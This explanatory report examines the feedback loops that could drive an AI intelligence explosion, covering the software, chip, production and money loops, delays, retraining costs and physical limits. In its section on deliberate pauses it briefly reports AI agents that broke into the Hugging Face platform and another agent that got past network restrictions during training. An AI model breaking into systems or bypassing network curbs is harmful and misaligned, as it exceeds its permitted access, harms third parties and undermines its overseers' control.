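Forethought suggests combining loops by adding up their values of r. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates. This rule follows from the eigenvalue condition when AI does all the research and each technology multiplies the same pool of AI labour. For example, doubling both software efficiency and chip performance gives four times as many AI researchers, all of whom can work on either software or chips. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, each loop would slow down alone, but together they would accelerate because the total is 1.1.

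In the chip production loop, robots build more factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so r is about 1 before any improvement in technology. If the robots also get better, r exceeds 1. Scarce raw materials would reduce r, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

The table gives their estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate once AI has fully automated the relevant work.

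| Loop | Forethought's estimate of r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production alone | Robustly above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | Sum of the two | 75% |
| All three | Sum of all three | 90% |

Forethought describe the piece as a rough research note, and the percentages are judgements rather than model outputs. The percentages leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which would make acceleration less likely. A reliable estimate of r comfortably above 1 would make acceleration almost certain, so the figure of 65 per cent for chip technology shows that Forethought put little weight on their own estimate.

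Forethought gives a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the first two loops accelerates alone, and a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the three does. If the loops were independent, these figures would be 82.5 and 96.5 per cent. Forethought's are lower because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. For example, if extra compute adds little intelligence, both chip loops are weaker, and if extra intelligence adds little to research, all three are.

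The loop most likely to accelerate is also the one Forethought expects AI to automate last. The 90 per cent figure is therefore of little use for predicting the next few years, when people will still build the factories.

### The money loop

Better AI models already bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is happening at individual companies, and they cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, which means it has slightly more than tripled each year.

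In a technical loop, AI improves an algorithm or a chip, so a company gets more capability from the same budget. The money loop increases the budget itself, even if people do all the research.

Investors' expectations matter more than revenue for now, since outside investment pays for most of AI companies' spending. A promising model can attract investment long before it earns revenue. The loop can also weaken without a technical setback if investors lose confidence or borrowing becomes expensive. Cunningham and colleagues found no credible estimates of how much an improvement in capability changes the terms on which AI companies raise money.

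They add the money loop to their condition for acceleration in two places, because a company can use new compute to train its next model or to do research. If r is 1, as in their calibration, and if the effect of extra data is ignored, the condition is

software loop + 6.5 × m + 6.5 × m × s > 1

Here m is how much spending on compute rises for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and s is compute's share of research effort, about two thirds if researchers' pay is a third of the cost. The software loop's strength is 6.5 times the increase in research effort per point.

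Cunningham and colleagues haven't yet estimated this version of the condition, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. If research effort rises by 9 per cent per point, the software loop contributes about 0.59, and m must be at least 4 per cent. If effort rises by only 3 per cent, the loop contributes about 0.2, and m must be at least 7 per cent. Fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in efficiency would add about 18 points a year. At that rate, revenue that triples each year grows by about 6 per cent per point, between the two thresholds.

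So a single company could already be near the point where the software and money loops together accelerate, although the software loop alone falls short. This acceleration wouldn't be strictly self-sustaining, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing. The 6 per cent figure is also generous, because it is based on the assumptions that better models cause all the growth in revenue and that spending on compute grows in proportion. Some of the revenue growth must come from salespeople, new products and customers who are only now discovering existing models.

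This point is harder for the whole economy to pass than for one company. A company that earns more can buy chips that a rival would otherwise have bought, but this doesn't increase the world's total supply. If every AI company has more to spend, they bid up the price of chips until manufacturers build new factories. Part of the extra money goes to chipmakers as profit, so the loop is weaker than one would expect from the growth in spending.

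Capital is another limit. If AI investment took 1 per cent of the world's output and tripled every year while output hardly grew, it would take 81 per cent after four years and could not triple again. Cunningham and colleagues call this running out of GDP. To last longer, the money loop needs either cheaper computation, which the chip technology loop could supply, or AI that makes the whole economy grow much faster.

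There is little sign of the second so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Users may gain much more than these figures suggest, since another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite finds that chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than AI companies earn in revenue. But the value that users keep doesn't give the companies money for chips, although it may help them raise prices later.

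Even a company with enough money and chips can't train a model until a data centre can house and power the chips. Local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion. A cancelled project delays the money loop even when investors are still willing to pay.

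## How fast can each loop turn, and how far can it go?

Every loop has delays, such as chips waiting for a data centre before they can contribute to the next model. Together, these delays make up the loop's generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go once round the loop and begin to help produce the next one. Even a fast loop can run out of room for improvement.

### Delays in each loop

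| Change | Typical delay | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model | Days to weeks | Preparing examples and tests | Collecting users' reactions, safety tests |
| Training a new model | About three months | The run itself, through more efficient algorithms | Calculations that depend on earlier ones, safety tests |
| Making better chips | Many months | Design and checking | Manufacturing, installing new machines |
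| Building a chip factory | Years | Planning, and construction if robots improve | Moving and assembling equipment, permits |
| Turning a new material into a product | 10 to 20 years | The search and the first tests | Tests of durability, changes to factories |

The delays for training, chips and factories come from Forethought's 2025 essay, and the delay for materials comes from the estimate in *AI4X Roadmap*. Some work now moves faster. Cursor updates its coding agent about every five hours. Anthropic surpassed its best model of November 2025 within five months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had put the usual gap between frontier models at one to two years. Even five months is longer than a training run, because a company also has to choose the algorithms and data and test the result.

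For chips, "many months" covers only the time after the design is finished. Google worked on its eighth-generation chips for two years before announcing them. A manufacturer can start printing a new design within weeks, but the first few chips add little to the total supply. Forethought estimated from Nvidia's revenue that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already existed. The world's AI compute has recently doubled every seven months, partly because each new chip does more, so a new design may now add substantially to total compute sooner than Forethought assumed.

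AI can most easily shorten the time spent thinking. Suppose a new model takes five months, three of them for the training run. If AI did all the other work instantly, the cycle would still take three months. Shortening it further would require a shorter training run, and more chips help with that only up to a point, since each update to a model starts from the result of the previous one. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far such time-intensive processes could hold back progress.

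People can also stop a loop on purpose. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent in another of its training runs got past network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

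A two-week pause adds about 15 per cent to a three-month training run. If AI had shortened the run to two weeks, the same pause would double it. Safety reviews and permits could therefore take up a growing share of the cycle as everything else gets faster.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining slows the software loop only modestly, provided training runs get shorter as research speeds up. In Forethought's median case, AI software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To account for retraining, Forethought adds a sixth doubling, which an AI company uses to train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. Acceleration then takes about 20 per cent longer.

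The delay matters much more if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought's toy models of this case start with software that doubles roughly every month, about ten times the recent pace. The table gives the months until capability becomes infinite in the equations.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
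|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Forethought consider the values in the last row very extreme, and conclude that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand. Post-training is the main exception because it needs no new pretraining run. How much time this would save depends on how far developers can improve a model without replacing it.

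Davidson and Houlden ran a fuller simulation for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimate a 57 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would compress at least three years of progress into one, and an 18 per cent chance that it would compress ten. Adding retraining hardly changed these figures. But the simulation assumes that training runs halve in length each time the pace of progress doubles, and there may be a limit to how short runs can get.

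### Why fixed cycles never reach infinity

Many growth models treat improvement as continuous, as if each discovery began to help with the next one immediately. In a common version, the speed of progress is proportional to a power p of capability, A:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Growth is exponential if p is 1, and capability becomes infinite on a particular date if p is above 1. When AI does all the research, Jones's equation has this form with p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when r does. Such dates are poor forecasts. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites an earlier prediction of this kind, that the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

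Ord shows that the infinite result depends on ignoring the generation time. If p is 2, capability starts at 1, and k is 1 per year, the continuous equation gives infinite capability after one year. If improvements instead arrive only every 12 months, and each round adds the square of the current level, capability rises from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

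To reach infinity in a finite time, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds, so the rounds have to keep getting shorter. The table compares rounds of fixed length with rounds that each take half as long as the one before.

| Round | Finished after, with fixed rounds | Finished after, with halving rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 36 months | 21 months |
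| 4 | 48 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 60 months | 23.25 months |
| 10 | 120 months | 23.98 months |

The halving rounds (12 + 6 + 3 + …) add up to 24 months. Even if each round raised capability by only 1, capability would pass every finite level within those 24 months. Ord finds an early version of this idea in a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, in which computers double in speed after two years, then after another year, then after six months. But in the table's example, the tenth round would last about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute, too short to train and test a model.

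The rounds also have to shrink fast enough that their total length is finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. If they took 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on (12 months divided by the number of the round), their total length would grow without limit, and capability would stay finite on every date. Capability must also grow past every fixed ceiling as the rounds continue. If the gains were 1, ½, ¼ and so on, they would never add up to more than 2, however short the rounds were.

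In continuous models, growth that outpaces every exponential but stays finite needs an unusual formula, such as A growing at a rate proportional to A × log A. When the loop moves in steps, increasing returns normally produce this kind of growth.

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, the program that gives it instructions and tools. But the agent would probably soon run out of improvements if its model stayed the same. Larger gains need slower loops, which range from months for better pretraining to decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography. He therefore expects growth in an explosion to speed up while the cycles are getting shorter, continue as a fast exponential once they reach their minimum length, and level off as capability approaches a ceiling.

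That exponential growth could still be very fast. If the shortest possible cycle took a month and each cycle doubled capability, capability would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord also points out that AI could be dangerous without changing the shape of the curve, since a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's argument implies that accelerating doublings don't show that a loop is heading towards infinity, because doublings also accelerate in the example with fixed 12-month rounds. Measurements over a limited period can't settle the question either, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves later. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

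### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into a growth equation. He calculates a reproduction number, similar to the number of people that each infected person goes on to infect:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next model, and σ (sigma) is how much the improvement lowers productivity by using up easier ideas. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3 per cent, but half of that gain is lost because reviewers can't keep up, and using up easier ideas lowers productivity by 1 per cent. The reproduction number is then χa/σ = 0.5 × 3 / 1 = 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from cycle to cycle if this number is above 1 and fade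 if it is below 1.

The delay sets a maximum rate for this growth:

fastest growth rate = ln(reproduction number) / τ

where τ (tau) is the delay in years. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year. More staff and chips can bring the loop closer to this maximum but can't exceed it. Shortening the delay to three months raises the maximum to about fivefold a year.

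Burtsev's main scenarios all use a six-month delay and differ only in the recursive gain, *a*. He measures capability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current methods. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

| Recursive gain, a | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
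| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 0.5, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AGI still arrives more than two years earlier than without feedback. With a gain of 15, the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes less time than one trip round the loop. Because feedback arrives six months late, all the research behind that transition comes from systems that had not yet reached AGI. A delay slows compounding, but the transition can still be abrupt if earlier systems already contribute a great deal.

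These aren't forecasts. Burtsev took the 24-year baseline from expert surveys and chose the two thresholds for illustration, and nobody has measured *a*. In his model, the reproduction number always falls below 1 eventually, because ideas become harder to find near the limit, but a new kind of architecture could raise the limit and start another burst.

He also tests what happens if data centres can't keep up. Suppose superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and the world has twice as much as AGI needs when the software reaches AGI. Compute then has to grow 50-fold. At the 28 per cent annual growth Burtsev assumes, this takes almost 16 years, longer than the 11.8 years the software needs with a gain of 3. If compute kept tripling every year, as it has recently, it would take less than four years. The limit may therefore depend more on how long the data-centre building boom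 lasts than on software.

### Room before physical limits

Forethought estimates that the software loop could increase effective compute by about 12 more orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the chip technology loop by 6, and chip production on Earth by 5.

The software estimate starts from the human brain. If the brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, it performs about 10^24 over 30 years of learning. Forethought assumes that the first AI as capable as a top human will need 10^29 calculations to train, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as a person. It adds another seven for improvements beyond the brain's efficiency.

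Those seven are largely guesswork. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, give a range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude for software as a whole, and Davidson and Houlden give 6 to 16. They multiply the estimated gains from seven possible improvements on human learning. More data might help by a factor of 10 to 100,000, because the brain has about 100,000 times as many connections as moments of experience to learn from, whereas developers often train language models on about 20 tokens per parameter. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and a better learning algorithm a factor of 3 to 30. With the other four factors, the product ranges from about 10^4 to 10^14. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap.

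The comparison with the brain also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain long before any individual began to learn. An AI system may have to use compute to acquire what a child is born with. Past progress gives little reason to expect such large gains either. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold, or almost three orders of magnitude, since 2019. If it kept halving every nine months, a reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 30 years. A strong software loop could get there sooner, but only if that much improvement is possible.

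The chip technology estimate has a firmer basis in physics. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and it allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If a calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for the chips available in early 2025. This leaves room for a little over six orders of magnitude of improvement. But Epoch AI estimates that the current way of making chips can provide only about a 200-fold improvement, or about two orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether engineers can build practical chips near Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go beyond it.

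Energy limits how far chip production can grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, a share that could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would increase the energy available to AI chips 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. This ceiling ignores other uses of land and sunlight, and some of the increase has already happened because AI's electricity use has grown since the estimate. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

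Reaching even the limit on Earth would take a long time by software standards. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year, using current physical technology and plenty of AI labour. At that rate, growing by five orders of magnitude would take about 17 years. Better technology might shorten this. Forethought point out that fruit flies can multiply their numbers, and therefore their brains, within days. But a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a factory that makes general-purpose chips may never reproduce so quickly.

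The three estimates add up to 23 orders of magnitude, but progress need not be steady. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude, then progress slows until chips and factories catch up.

### From effective compute to ability

Forethought estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has recently produced one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By that measure, a software gain of 12 orders of magnitude would amount to about four more such jumps, not a trillion-fold increase in intelligence. Davidson and Houlden accept that this may be too optimistic, because AI companies may have to use much of their future compute to produce good training data.

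The size of a jump in ability is also hard to measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord argues that general measures of AI have this problem too, and that people often disagree about which scale is more natural.

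Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only reached 100 per cent. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete is somewhat similar. A system with an infinite score might still learn slowly or lack creativity, because the test doesn't measure those things. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed at work whose quality can't be checked automatically, even with unlimited effective compute.

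*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that effective compute combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Gains in efficiency alone eventually stop helping, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. A company could use up several orders of magnitude of effective compute growth on efficiency without automating the rest of its research.

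### Which countries and companies would take part

Slower loops depend on more companies outside the AI developer. A software explosion could run entirely on chips that an AI company already has. Improving chips requires the companies that design and make them, and building more factories requires much of the industrial economy. The table summarises what Forethought expect.

| Source of rapid progress | Who would control it | Countries most likely to take part |
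|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Owners of existing AI chips and the best algorithms | The United States |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with influence for chip designers, foundries and toolmakers | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | All of these, plus mining, construction and energy companies | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |

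Forethought's main worry about progress in software alone is that one country, or even one company, could gain a very large lead. Suppliers would have little time to respond. A foundry can hold back a company that needs new chips over a period of years by refusing to deliver them, but it can do little about a burst of progress that ends within months and runs on chips the company already has. Forethought thinks authoritarian countries might have an advantage in a longer expansion, because they can approve construction quickly and may be able to invest more of their income.

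A lead in software would be smaller if other companies could copy the improvements. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations share their advances freely, and none has a reproduction number above 1 on its own. They move from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in a scenario with closed laboratories, even though the open group puts in 20 per cent less effort and has a longer delay. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show that secrecy could slow the field while helping the leader stay ahead.

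Fast software progress might not bring equally fast progress in physical technology. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* contrasts a software loop that could play out over months with hardware and robot loops that might take five to 20 years. Mathematics could advance as quickly as the software, but AI scientists working on batteries or medicines would soon need more laboratories, robots and test results than the world could supply.

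Forethought also describes a scenario in which a large software explosion greatly shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. AI could plan construction better, choose more useful experiments and design robots that are easier to make. But existing factories, many of them outside the United States, would have to build the first of those robots, so the country with the best software could still depend on other countries for its machines.
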